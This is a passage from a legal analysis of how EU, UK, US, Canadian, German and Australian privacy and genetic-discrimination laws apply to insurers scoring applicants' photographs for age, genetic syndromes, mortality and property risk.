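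Case 4 probably falls outside Article 9. The score for the applicant's house is personal data, because the insurer attaches it to her policy, but neither the picture nor the score normally reveals anything about her health. A picture showing a wheelchair ramp might be different if the model took the ramp into account. The house may also be a proxy for ethnicity or religion, which Article 9 protects too, but a rough statistical association with a group does not reveal that a particular person belongs to it. Under the ordinary rules, the insurer still needs a lawful ground for scoring the picture and must tell the applicant where it got the data. She can object if that ground is the insurer's legitimate interest.

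### The UK regulator's approach to inferences

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, has given narrower guidance. In its view, an inference is special category data if an organisation can draw it with reasonable certainty. A possible inference or an educated guess does not count, even if it turns out to be right, unless the organisation is processing the data specifically to treat someone differently because of the inference. This guidance is closer to Szpunar's opinion than to the court's judgment. UK courts may take account of EU judgments made after 2020, including these three, but do not have to follow them.

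For insurers, the ICO's exception matters more than its general rule. The insurers in cases 1, 2 and 3 compute their scores to treat applicants differently, so the scores should count as special category data in the UK too, however uncertain they are. The UK and EU approaches are more likely to differ when nobody wanted the health information. If an underwriter sees an identity photograph, wonders whether the applicant has jaundice and does nothing about it, the guess would probably fall outside Article 9 under the ICO's guidance. Under the EU judgments, once the guess was in the file, the underwriter's lack of interest would not be enough on its own to keep it outside Article 9.

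### Why an age estimator may not process biometric data

Software can measure a face without processing biometric data. A face-recognition model learns to give similar numbers to two pictures of the same person, whereas an age estimator learns to give similar numbers to people of the same age. If the numbers inside the age estimator cannot distinguish one 50-year-old from another, they do not "allow or confirm" anyone's unique identification, which the definition of biometric data requires.

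Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested this on 14 models. Seven estimate age, and the others include a face-recognition model and several general-purpose image models. He showed each model pairs of photographs and measured how similar the numbers it produced internally were for the two photographs. A pair counted as a match if the similarity exceeded a threshold, which he set so that only 1% of pairs showing different people would pass. He then counted how often each model missed a pair showing the same person.

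| Type of model | Missed matches, easiest photographs | Missed matches, photographs up to 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 0.23% | 2.4% |
| General-purpose image models | 21–76% | 96–98% |
| Age estimators | 27–95% | 97–99% |

*Results from Marshalkin, with 1% of different-person pairs wrongly accepted and the best layer of each model.*

Identity checks normally use a much stricter threshold. The US federal standard allows at most one false match in 10,000 and recommends missing fewer than 5% of true matches. At that threshold, the age estimators missed at least 64% of true matches even on the easiest photographs, far too many for border checks or bank logins.

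But Marshalkin goes too far in concluding that all the age estimators perform at or near chance. A model with no information about identity would miss about 99% of true matches at the 1% setting, and the best age estimator missed 27%. When he trained an extra component to pick out identity from each model's internal numbers, the same age estimator missed 2% of matches on the easiest photographs and 67% on those taken decades apart. He replies that adding the component creates a new face-recognition system, and that the same argument would make every photograph biometric data, which Recital 51 rules out. That answer is reasonable for an operator that discards the internal numbers at once, but weaker for one that keeps them.

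Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which makes that age estimator and would benefit from a narrow definition. He discloses this, and among the age estimators, his employer's product gave the results least favourable to his case, so there is no sign that he hid anything. A more serious problem for insurers is that he did not test health models. FAHR-Face began as a general model of faces, and the two best general-purpose models in his experiment retained more information about identity than six of the seven age estimators. If an insurer stored the 768 numbers that FAHR-Face produces for each applicant so that it could rescore applicants later, his results would not show that those numbers are anonymous. He also accepts that a model built on face-recognition software would retain identity.

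Under Article 9, however, such a test is probably unnecessary because the purpose of the processing matters, and an insurer that estimates age or mortality is not trying to identify the applicant, whom it already knows by name. The ICO reached this conclusion in 2022 about Yoti, a British company that sells age estimation, without deciding whether Yoti's software produces biometric data. Under the EDPB's video guidelines, software that only classifies people, for example by age or gender, also falls outside the rule on biometric data. Marshalkin notes that later EDPB guidance on face recognition is broader and that some national authorities now read the exception more narrowly. Even so, the biometric rule fits all four cases poorly, and the applicants in cases 1, 2 and 3 have a much better argument that the insurer is processing health data.

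### What an insurer must do

To process health data, an insurer usually needs either the applicant's explicit consent or a national law that permits the processing. Article 9 of the GDPR has no exception for health data needed for a contract, although an insurer can process other data, such as an address, on that basis. The insurer also needs a lawful ground under Article 6, and it must assess the risks in advance if it handles health data on a large scale. Regulators can fine a company that breaks Article 9 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

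Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if an insurer refuses to quote until the applicant uploads a selfie. Under Article 7, regulators and courts must give the greatest weight to whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not require. A life insurer can argue that it has to assess health somehow, but it would be harder to argue that it needs a photograph to do so, since insurers did without one for centuries.

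A possible solution comes from the Meta judgment, in which the court said that Facebook users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need without giving up the service altogether, and that Meta should offer an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". For an insurer, the obvious alternative is the ordinary questionnaire and medical examination. But if a selfie produces an offer in minutes and an examination takes two months, an applicant who needs cover for a mortgage may feel that she has little choice. It is also unclear how much extra an insurer could appropriately charge people who refuse the selfie.

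An insurer would have a weak argument for collecting pictures that applicants have posted online without their consent under Article 9's exception for data that people have "manifestly" made public. In the Meta case, the court required a deliberate choice to make the sensitive data accessible to everyone. Someone who posts a holiday picture has not chosen to publish a mortality score that she has never seen.

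Some countries have passed laws that reduce the need for consent. Dutch law lets insurers process health data that they need to assess a risk, unless the applicant has objected. Irish law allows insurers to process health data where this is necessary and proportionate for an insurance policy. German life insurers have generally relied on consent forms. In the UK, a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 lets insurers process health and genetic data that they need to underwrite policies, administer them or handle claims, if the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The insurer must also have a written policy explaining how it complies. The condition does not list biometric data, so an insurer that matches faces to check identity needs another exception.

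These exceptions limit how much an applicant gains by showing that a score is health data, because a law that lets insurers use health data then covers the score too. Her remaining argument is usually that the score is not necessary. The CJEU said in OT that courts must judge necessity together with data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect no more data than their purpose requires. Recital 39 states that organisations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means.

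This could be a serious obstacle. The French regulator, the CNIL, applied similar reasoning in July 2025 to cameras that estimated the age of customers in tobacco shops. It called them "neither necessary nor proportionate" without needing to decide whether they processed biometric data. The comparison is imperfect because those cameras scanned everyone who walked in, whereas an insurance applicant uploads her own picture. But the insurer in case 1 already has the applicant's date of birth and can ask her about smoking and illness. To show that it also needs the age gap, it would have to know how much the gap improves its predictions. No published study has measured this for life insurance applicants. The insurer in case 3 has the same difficulty. The insurer in case 2 could ask for medical evidence before relying on the flag, if the law allows it.

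Where a computer makes the whole decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions add further conditions.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission came close to proposing a much narrower Article 9. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, leaked in November 2025. The draft would have protected most special categories of data, including health data, only if the data "directly" reveal the sensitive fact about a particular person. This would have reversed much of the effect of OT, Meta and Lindenapotheke. Scores like those in cases 1 and 3 would probably have lost their protection, because a model infers them. An applicant in case 2 might still have argued that a file naming her syndrome reveals it directly.

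Supporters of a narrower rule reasonably argued that if almost any fact can reveal something sensitive once a company has enough data, Article 9 loses its focus on the information that most needs protection. But the leaked wording would have given people the least protection against inference, the technique that makes seemingly harmless data revealing. The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal later that month.

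The published version instead contained two new exceptions to Article 9. One lets people confirm their identity with biometric data that remain under their control. The other covers sensitive data that end up in an AI system by accident. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, welcomed the AI exception in principle but asked for adjustments, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

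An insurer could not use the AI exception to justify a health score. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May 2026 draft from the member states, limits the exception to data that are "incidental and residual" and excludes sensitive data that are necessary for the purpose. A company that trains a model on photographs and death records wants the health information, so it would still need consent or another existing exception. The draft also excludes sensitive data that people enter as prompts to an AI system, and a selfie that an applicant submits for scoring is much like such a prompt.

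The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the existing definition of personal data and added safeguards to the exceptions for AI training and biometric verification. Another part of their text has drawn more criticism. The campaign group noyb argues that it would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for almost anything that involves AI. If that is right, the change would mostly help the insurer in case 4, which needs only an ordinary lawful ground. The other three insurers would gain little, because a legitimate interest does not lift the ban in Article 9.

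Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until it has its own position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In December 2026 the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that work in the Parliament had paused because of a split within its largest group, the EPP. Article 9 therefore still has its original wording, and the court's broad reading of it still applies.

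## US privacy law: which statutes cover inferences and which exempt insurers

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Instead, Congress and the states have passed separate privacy statutes for particular industries and kinds of data. An applicant who objects to a photo-based health score must therefore show that a statute both covers health information inferred by a model and binds her insurer. Many statutes meet only one of these conditions. Washington State's definition of health data fits such scores best, but the state exempts most of what an insurer collects from applicants. The main federal law on financial privacy binds every insurer but barely regulates how an insurer may use a score.

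### HIPAA

The federal privacy rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) defines health information as information in any form that "relates to the past, present, or future physical or mental health or condition" of a person, if one of several listed bodies created or received it. The definition does not require a diagnosis, a doctor's involvement or accuracy, so it would cover a health score that a health insurer computes from a selfie.

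The HIPAA Privacy Rule binds most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their bills, and health plans. Health plans include health insurers and most long-term-care insurers, but not life, disability-income or motor insurers. The rule's definition of health information can include information created by life insurers, even though the rule doesn't bind them.

HIPAA therefore does not protect the applicants in cases 1, 3 and 4. In case 2 it protects the syndrome flag if the insurer sells health insurance, but mainly against disclosure to others, because its privacy rule includes underwriting among the "health care operations" for which a health plan may use information without asking the patient. Other federal rules restrict health insurers' use of genetic information and stop them from basing the price of individual policies on health.

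HIPAA has more influence on who can build the models. A hospital can share records freely once it has removed a standard list of identifying details, but that list includes full-face photographs, so the hospital would need another legal route, such as the patients' authorisation, to give a vendor portraits like those used to train FAHR-Face. HIPAA stops protecting a copy of a medical record once a life insurer has obtained it with the applicant's permission.

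### Gramm-Leach-Bliley and the state insurance rules

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) covers banks, securities firms and insurers. It protects "personally identifiable financial information" that a customer provides, that results from a transaction, or that the company has "otherwise obtained". Federal regulators read "financial" to include any information a company obtains about someone in connection with a financial product. That reading covers an insurer's health score.

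GLBA gives the applicant little protection. It requires companies to explain their privacy practices, keep data secure, and let customers opt out of some sharing with unaffiliated companies. It does not stop an insurer from asking for a selfie, scoring it and using the score to raise the premium, or from sending the selfie to a vendor that scores it on the insurer's behalf.

Congress left the enforcement of GLBA's privacy rules against insurers to the states, and many states based their rules on an NAIC template, Model 672. Unlike GLBA, Model 672 treats health information separately and requires the customer's authorisation before an insurer discloses it. But the exceptions include underwriting and ratemaking, the purposes for which an insurer would want a face score.

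An older NAIC template, Model 670, gives applicants more protection, though only a minority of states have adopted it. California's version covers information gathered in an insurance transaction "from which judgments can be made about an individual's" health, habits or other characteristics. A selfie submitted for scoring fits that description well. If a life insurer declines an applicant or offers cover at more than its standard rate, it must give her specific reasons or tell her that she can request them.

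This duty applies even if the insurer built the model itself, so it could help the applicants in cases 1 and 3. What would count as a specific reason in case 3 is less clear. "Your mortality score was above our cut-off" is accurate, but gives the applicant nothing to check or correct. For motor insurance, the duty covers a higher rate only if the insurer relied on information that differs from what the applicant supplied, and a score for a house does not usually contradict anything on the form.

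### Washington's broad definition

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, was meant to protect health information that HIPAA does not cover. It applies to personal information that identifies someone's "past, present, or future physical or mental health status". This expressly includes information that a company derives from non-health data to link a person with a health condition or measurement, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data by any means, including algorithms or machine learning".

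The syndrome flag in case 2 fits these words almost exactly. The age gap in case 1 and the mortality score in case 3 probably fit too, and the house score in case 4 probably does not, for much the same reasons as under the GDPR.

Companies covered by the Act need consent to collect health data beyond what is necessary for a service the consumer requested. They need a separate signed authorisation to sell the data, and consumers can sue under the state's consumer-protection law.

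However, the Act exempts personal information that is "governed by and collected, used, or disclosed pursuant to" GLBA, and similarly exempts information covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act or the state insurance commissioner's privacy rules. A selfie in an insurance application is very likely exempt on at least one of these grounds. The exemption applies to the information, not the whole company, so an insurer must still comply for data it collects outside its insurance business.

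A vendor may face more restrictions than an insurer. For example, a vendor might offer a free app that guesses users' ages from their faces, keep the results, and later sell them to advertisers. GLBA probably doesn't govern that data because the users weren't applying for insurance, so the vendor would need their signed authorisation for the sale. If the same vendor scores a selfie for a life insurer during an application, the GLBA exemption probably applies, even if the software and score are identical.

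### Inferences under California law

The California Consumer Privacy Act is more general. Its definition of personal information includes "inferences drawn from any of the information identified in this subdivision" to create a profile of someone's characteristics, predispositions or behaviour. Sensitive personal information, which has stricter rules, includes personal information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health". The scores in cases 1, 2 and 3 would probably meet both definitions.

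California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, confirmed in a 2022 opinion that people who ask a company what it knows about them are entitled to see its inferences. The company need not reveal its algorithm if that is a trade secret, but it cannot withhold an inference just because it made the inference itself or used public information. That reasoning would cover the house score in case 4, even though the street-level picture is public.

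The California Act also exempts personal information that an insurer or other company collects or processes subject to GLBA, although people can still sue after certain data breaches. State regulations in force since January 2026 clarify that an insurer large enough for the Act to cover must follow it for personal information that the state's Insurance Code does not govern, such as data on website visitors who have not applied for any product.

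The boundary could matter for marketing. Someone who uploads a photograph to a tool like SelfieQuote is asking the price of a policy, so insurance law probably governs the data. If an insurer instead ran a game that guessed visitors' ages and used the guesses to target advertisements, the visitors would have a good claim to the Act's rights. In all four test cases the customer has applied for insurance, so the exemption probably defeats a claim under the Act.

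### The Illinois biometric Act

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, has led to many more lawsuits than the other state statutes because individuals can sue without proving financial loss. A company must get a written release before it collects a biometric identifier. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

The Act defines a biometric identifier as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face templates that software extracted from photographs. The Act also covers biometric information, which is information based on such an identifier and "used to identify an individual".

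A health score probably meets neither definition. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that numerical "face signatures" were not biometric identifiers because they could not identify anyone. A company that discards its model's internal numbers could rely on that reasoning more easily than one that stores them.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act rarely applies to insurers, because it does not apply "in any manner" to a financial institution, or its affiliate, that is subject to the privacy provisions of the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. This exemption covers the whole company, unlike those in Washington and California. The customers who sued Lemonade relied partly on the Illinois Act before they settled.

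The exemption does not automatically protect an insurer's vendor. A vendor might argue that it is also a financial institution because it processes data for insurers, but if that argument fails, it has to defend its software under the Act's definitions. An Illinois applicant whose premium rose after a face scan may therefore have a better claim against the vendor than against the insurer.

There is a reasonable case for exemptions like these, because insurers already answer to insurance regulators and two sets of privacy rules could conflict. But GLBA gives applicants far fewer rights than the state laws it displaces, so whether the exemptions leave a gap depends largely on state insurance rules.

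### The NAIC's revision of Model 672

The NAIC first tried to write a new model law, and a draft of its *Insurance Consumer Privacy Protection Model Law #674* (2023) appeared in January 2023. According to the law firm Carlton Fields' *New Draft Privacy Model Blooms From NAIC*, the draft's definition of personal information included inferences about a person's inclinations, and the draft gave states the option of letting individuals sue. The definition might not have covered a health score, because "inclinations" suggests shopping habits more than heart disease, but it would have given an applicant some text to rely on. By July 2023 the draft also had a section on adverse underwriting decisions.

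In June 2024 the NAIC's privacy working group voted to abandon Model 674 and revise Model 672 instead. According to NOLHGA (2024), the association of state life and health guaranty funds, most comments favoured this, but consumer representatives said the industry's proposed edits to Model 672 did not go far enough. NABIP (2024), which represents insurance agents, welcomed the decision because it preserved continuity.

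On 24 July 2026, the working group published a full draft of the NAIC's revised *Privacy of Consumer Financial and Health Information Regulation* (2026). Its definitions do not mention inferences, but its broadest category, nonpublic personal information, includes any personally identifiable information that is linked or reasonably linkable to an identified person, unless it is de-identified or publicly available. A score in an applicant's file would count. The house score in case 4 would also count, because it is not public even if the picture is.

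The draft's narrower categories fit face scores less well:

- **Health information** must relate to a person's health and be "created by or derived from a health care provider or the consumer". It excludes age and gender.
- **Sensitive personal information** covers race or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, citizenship, genetic information, and biometric data that may be used for identification. Health is not on the list.
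- **Biometric data** excludes "any data generated from a digital or physical photograph" unless someone generates it to identify a specific individual.

Under the health definition, whether a score counts as health information could depend on where the insurer got the photograph. A score computed from a selfie the applicant uploaded is derived from her in the ordinary sense of the word. If the insurer found a picture a friend had posted, it could argue that the same score came from neither her nor a doctor. In case 1, it could also argue that "58" is an age and therefore excluded. The exclusion is better read as covering only a person's actual age, but the draft does not say so.

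Winning that argument would change little, because the draft mostly regulates disclosure. It lets an insurer use personal information to process a transaction that the consumer requested, and it keeps the exceptions for underwriting and ratemaking. It also requires consumers to opt in before an insurer discloses sensitive information, but that category does not include health, and the requirement has its own exception for underwriting.

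The new rights of access and correction would be more useful. An applicant could ask for the personal information that the insurer and its vendors hold about her, and the insurer would have 45 days to respond. She could also ask it to correct the score. But the insurer could refuse if the information is "accurate and complete", and it might argue that 58 accurately records the model's output. It could usually also refuse if someone else created the information, as with most vendors' scores. She could still add a statement of disagreement to her file.

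Vendors would face tighter limits. An insurer's contract would have to forbid the vendor to process personal information for any purpose unrelated to its services for the insurer, except to meet legal obligations. So a vendor would struggle to justify keeping applicants' selfies to train a product for other customers. But the draft creates no right for individuals to sue, so applicants would depend on regulators to enforce it.

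The working group heard early reactions on 13 August, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). Life insurers wanted to keep GLBA's opt-out system, and mutual insurers had concerns about the opt-in provisions. Ken Klein, a consumer advocate, argued that insurers should generally need opt-in consent to share information for anything beyond the transaction a customer requested. Most of the discussion was about sharing, notices and costs, and the minutes contain no comment on inferred health or photographs. The omission may therefore be an oversight.

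The deadline for written comments was 22 September. The working group's chair, Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer of Rhode Island, had said in August that the group hoped to finish by December. The group scheduled a meeting for 16 November, but the NAIC's *Privacy Protections (H) Working Group* page listed no result or later draft as of 19 November. Once finished, the model would bind insurers only in states that adopted it.

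### When a face score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law from 1970, may help applicants more than the newer privacy laws because it was written partly for insurance and has no general exemption for insurers. It regulates consumer reports, which include credit reports but can cover much more than credit.

A vendor's face score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if three conditions hold. First, the score must concern one of the subjects listed in the Act, which include "personal characteristics" and "mode of living". Second, the vendor must expect insurers to use the score, or must have collected the information for them to use, in deciding whether someone is eligible for personal insurance. Third, the vendor must be a consumer reporting agency, which is roughly a company that regularly assembles or evaluates consumer information,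 for a fee, in order to supply such reports to others.

In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled cases against Milliman and Ingenix, which sold life and health insurers profiles based on applicants' prescription histories. The FTC treated both companies as consumer reporting agencies. A vendor that scores selfies on its own computers and sells the results to several life insurers looks similar, although it starts from a picture instead of pharmacy records. The vendor might argue that it only processes the insurer's own data as a contractor, and no court appears to have decided whether a company selling face scores is a consumer reporting agency.

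An insurer can avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act's duties on consumer reports by buying the software and running it on its own computers, because the vendor then sends it no information about applicants. FTC staff said in 2011 that selling software for processing such information does not by itself make a company a consumer reporting agency. A score from a model that the insurer built itself isn't a consumer report either.

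If the score is a consumer report, the insurer must notify the applicant when it takes adverse action based even partly on the score. Adverse action includes refusing cover and charging more. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a first-time applicant's price counts as an increase if it is higher than it would have been had the insurer not considered the report.

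Suppose the insurer in case 1 would charge the applicant $303 without the score, and charges less to people who look young. If it charges her $337 because she looks eight years older than she is, it must send her a notice. It does not have to send one to a woman who looks exactly 50 and pays $303, although she would have paid less if she looked younger.

The applicant may first learn from the notice that a vendor scored her photograph. The notice must name the vendor, give its contact details and explain that the vendor did not make the decision. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of her file and that she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete.

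But the notice need not explain why the premium rose. The FCRA requires insurers to disclose a numerical score only if it is a credit score. When the applicant requests her file, the vendor may withhold "any other risk scores or predictors", so she might receive her own selfie without the number that the vendor derived from it. In case 3 she could dispute a photograph of the wrong person, but a prediction she cannot see would be much harder to dispute.

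The FCRA also requires an applicant's consent before a consumer reporting agency gives an insurer medical information about her. Its definition of medical information uses almost the same words as Model 672, including the source requirement and the exclusion of age, so it is unclear for the same reasons whether the definition covers inferred scores.

### The statutes and the four test cases

The table covers cases where the insurer uses the score only for the customer's application. The row for draft Model 672 shows what would happen if a state adopted the July 2026 text.

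| Statute or rule | Case 1: age estimate | Case 2: syndrome flag | Case 3: mortality score | Case 4: house score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Does not bind a life insurer | Binds a health insurer but not a life insurer | Does not bind a life insurer | Does not bind a motor insurer |
| GLBA | Limits sharing, not scoring | Limits sharing, not scoring | Limits sharing, not scoring | Limits sharing, not scoring |
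| State laws based on Model 670 | Reasons for the higher premium | Reasons for a refusal | Reasons for the refusal, though perhaps only the score | Probably no reasons |
| Washington | Probably health data, but exempt | Health data, but probably exempt | Probably health data, but exempt | Probably not health data |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Covers the inference, but exempts the insurer's data | Same as case 1 | Same as case 1 | Same as case 1 |
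| Illinois | Exempts the insurer; vendor may be liable if it stores a face template | Same as case 1 | Same as case 1 | No biometric data |
| Draft Model 672 | Access to the score; insurer may call it "age", not health | Access to the flag, which is probably health information | Access to the score, which is probably health information | Access to the score, which is not health information |
| FCRA | Notice if an outside vendor supplied the score | Notice if an outside vendor supplied the flag | Notice if an outside vendor supplied the score | Probably a notice if an outside vendor supplied the score and the premium rose |

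## Genetic information: rules written for tests

Many countries restrict insurers' use of genetic information more tightly than their use of other health information. Most of these laws probably don't help the applicant in case 2, whose face suggests an inherited syndrome, any more than general privacy law does, because legislators defined genetic information in terms of tests and nobody has tested her.

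### How software recognises a syndrome

DeepGestalt, one of the three tools that Reiter and colleagues tested, compares a face with hundreds of genetic syndromes. The American company FDNA built it and offers it to health professionals through the Face2Gene app. Photographs of people with rare syndromes are scarce, so Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (*DeepGestalt*, 2018) first trained neural networks to recognise individuals, using 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. This taught the networks general features of faces. The developers then retrained them on 26,190 photographs of patients to tell 216 syndromes apart.

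Given a new photograph, the software finds the face, marks 130 points on it and cuts out regions such as the eyes, the nose and the lower half of the face. A separate network scores each region against every syndrome. The software then averages the scores and lists the syndromes in order of similarity.

The developers tested DeepGestalt on 502 photographs of patients whose diagnoses they knew. It put the right syndrome first 60% of the time and in its top ten 91% of the time. But every patient in the test had one of the 216 syndromes, so the test did not measure how often the software would wrongly flag a healthy person.

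That error rate matters far more to an insurer than to a genetics clinic. Suppose a syndrome affects one person in 2,000, and a model flags 90% of those who have it and 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 insurance applicants, it would correctly flag 45 of the 50 affected people and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Only about 4% of the flags would be right. The 1% figure is also optimistic, given how often DeepGestalt listed Angelman syndrome for unaffected people.

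A smaller experiment matters more for the law because software extracted some information about people's genes from photographs, without a biological sample. Noonan syndrome, which affects the face, growth and often the heart, can result from mutations in any of several genes. Gurovich and colleagues trained a version of DeepGestalt to predict which of five genes was responsible. It was right for 16 of 25 patients, compared with five expected by chance. The test group was tiny, and everyone in it had the syndrome.

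Newer tools depend less on a fixed list of syndromes. GestaltMatcher, a research system described in *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025), places similar faces close together, so a doctor can match a patient with others who have the same very rare disorder. In *Hierarchical Classification via Cascading Feature Elimination*, Hellmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2026) built FaceMesh2HPO, which converts a photograph into a three-dimensional mesh of 478 points. It then predicts individual traits from a standard medical vocabulary, such as a wide mouth, rather than naming a syndrome.

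FaceMesh2HPO was trained on 1,230 photographs of people with one of ten disorders, which 124 clinicians helped label, and on faces of people without a syndrome. On average, its trait models scored a randomly chosen face with a given trait higher than one without it 75% of the time. The best models reached about 89%, while the weakest were close to guessing. FaceMesh2HPO is therefore not a more accurate replacement for DeepGestalt. Its developers wanted to give doctors output they could check, but an insurer could use the same output to act on a pattern of facial traits without recording the name of a disease.

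### What each law counts as genetic information

| Law or code | Insurance covered | What triggers it | Relatives' illnesses | Does it cover the flag in case 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (2008) | Health | Genetic tests, genetic services, or disease in relatives | Protected | Probably not |
| Florida: 2020 extension | Health, life, disability and long-term care | Information from genetic testing for a condition without symptoms | Insurer may ask | Arguable, but probably not |
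| Canada: Genetic Non-Discrimination Act (2017) | All | A test of DNA, RNA or chromosomes | Insurer may ask | No |
| UK: Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance (2018) | Life, critical illness and income protection | A predictive genetic test result | Insurer may ask | No |
| Germany: Genetic Diagnosis Act (2009) | All, with exceptions for some large policies | A genetic examination or analysis; a general clause also names genetic characteristics | Not mentioned in the insurance rule | Probably not |
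| Australia: 2026 amendments | Life, including disability and critical illness | Information about genetic testing | Insurer may use diagnosed diseases | Probably not |

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) covers tests on the widest range of materials. It defines a genetic test as "an analysis of human DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins, or metabolites" that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. The Noonan experiment arguably meets the detection requirement, since the software was meant to identify a mutated gene, but it falls outside the definition because a photograph is not one of the listed materials.

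GINA also protects information about disease in an applicant's family members, which it counts as the applicant's own genetic information. If a health insurer scored a photograph of an applicant's father, concluded that he has a syndrome, and used that against her, she could argue that GINA covers the conclusion. She could not make that argument if the insurer scored her own photograph, even though her own face is better evidence about her than her father's.

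This gap in GINA matters less than it seems for the applicant in case 2. Federal rules already stop insurers from basing the price of ordinary individual health insurance on her health, and GINA doesn't apply to life insurance.

Florida filled part of that second gap in 2020 by extending its health-insurance rule to life, disability and long-term-care insurers. The law protects "information derived from genetic testing" for variations or mutations linked to a condition that is "asymptomatic at the time of testing". It excludes routine physical examinations "unless conducted purposefully to obtain genetic information".

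Those last words give the applicant in case 2 her best argument under any of the American definitions. They imply that a physical examination can sometimes count as genetic testing, and an insurer that runs a syndrome model on her face is deliberately seeking genetic information. But she would still have to persuade a court that inspecting a selfie is an examination, that the model detects mutations rather than facial features, and that a syndrome visible in her face is asymptomatic. She would probably fail on at least one point.

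Canada's Act applies to anyone who provides goods or services or enters into a contract, so it covers every kind of insurance, but its definition of a genetic test is narrower than GINA's. The test must be one that "analyzes DNA, RNA or chromosomes" for purposes such as predicting disease, diagnosis or prognosis (quoted in Rud and Uberoi, 2025, *How Old Are You, Actuarily?*). The flag in case 2 has such a purpose but falls outside the definition because it does not analyze DNA, RNA or chromosomes.

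The UK has no equivalent statute. Under a voluntary code agreed between the government and the insurance industry, insurers may not require or pressure anyone to take a genetic test. They may ask for the result of a predictive test someone has already taken only if the government has approved its use. The government has approved only one, for Huntington's disease, in applications for more than £500,000 of life cover. Because no test is approved for critical-illness or income-protection insurance, people can buy any amount of either without disclosing a predictive result, according to *Genetics and life insurance moratorium evaluation* (2022). The code concerns tests of genetic material, so it does not restrict face scans.

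Germany's Act comes closest to protecting genetic traits themselves. Section 18 forbids insurers to demand genetic examinations or to request, accept or use their results. But insurers may use existing results for life, disability and long-term-care annuity policies that pay more than €300,000, or more than €30,000 a year. The section applies only to genetic examinations and analyses, which for people already born means laboratory analysis of chromosomes, DNA, RNA or gene products. For a fetus, the Act's definition also covers examinations that estimate the probability of a genetic characteristic, which can include ultrasound. The legislature therefore knew that an image could reveal genetic information, but used the broader definition only for prenatal examinations.

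Section 4 of the German Act is more promising because its wording does not require a test. It says that nobody may be disadvantaged because of their own genetic characteristics or those of a genetic relative. An insurer could reply that the opening provisions limit the whole Act to genetic examinations, analyses, and the samples and data they produce. Section 4 also seems to cover only characteristics that actually exist. An applicant who is wrongly flagged has no such characteristic, so a literal reading would exclude the people with the strongest complaint. Laws based on test results avoid this problem because they also cover mistaken results.

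### Australia's ban

Australia has the newest of these laws. Parliament passed it on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 8 October, as Cueto reports in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026). The financial regulator ASIC enforces it, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million. The law replaced an industry moratorium that still let insurers ask for test results on larger policies, such as those with more than A$500,000 of death cover.

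The Act bars life insurers from soliciting or using "protected genetic information" when they decide whether to offer cover and on what terms. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), this means information about whether a person or genetic relative has had genetic testing, plans to have it, or has been recommended it, and information about the testing itself, including its results. The flag in case 2 contains no information about a test, so it probably falls outside the definition.

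The Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026), which accompanied draft regulations under the Act, justifies the focus on tests on the grounds that a genetic predisposition "can generally only be identified through genetic testing". This is true of most predispositions on the draft's list, such as BRCA1 variants, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer but have no recognisable effect on a carrier's face. It is less true of familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of very high cholesterol also on the list, because some people with it have yellowish deposits around their eyes, which a model could learn to detect in a selfie.

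The Act treats claims differently from applications. An insurer that wants to refuse a claim because of a pre-existing condition must generally disregard any genetic predisposition for which the customer had no clinical diagnosis when she took out the policy. This rule applies however the insurer learned about the predisposition. The insurer in case 2 could probably refuse to sell the applicant a policy because of the flag, but if it sold her one, it could not refuse her claim by treating an undiagnosed predisposition as a pre-existing condition.

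### Visible conditions and predicted ones

Genetic-discrimination laws mostly protect people from predictions about future illness, and let insurers that are allowed to ask about health consider existing illness. A life insurer may generally consider an applicant's colon cancer, even if an inherited mutation caused it. The laws give much more protection to a healthy applicant who has tested positive for that mutation.

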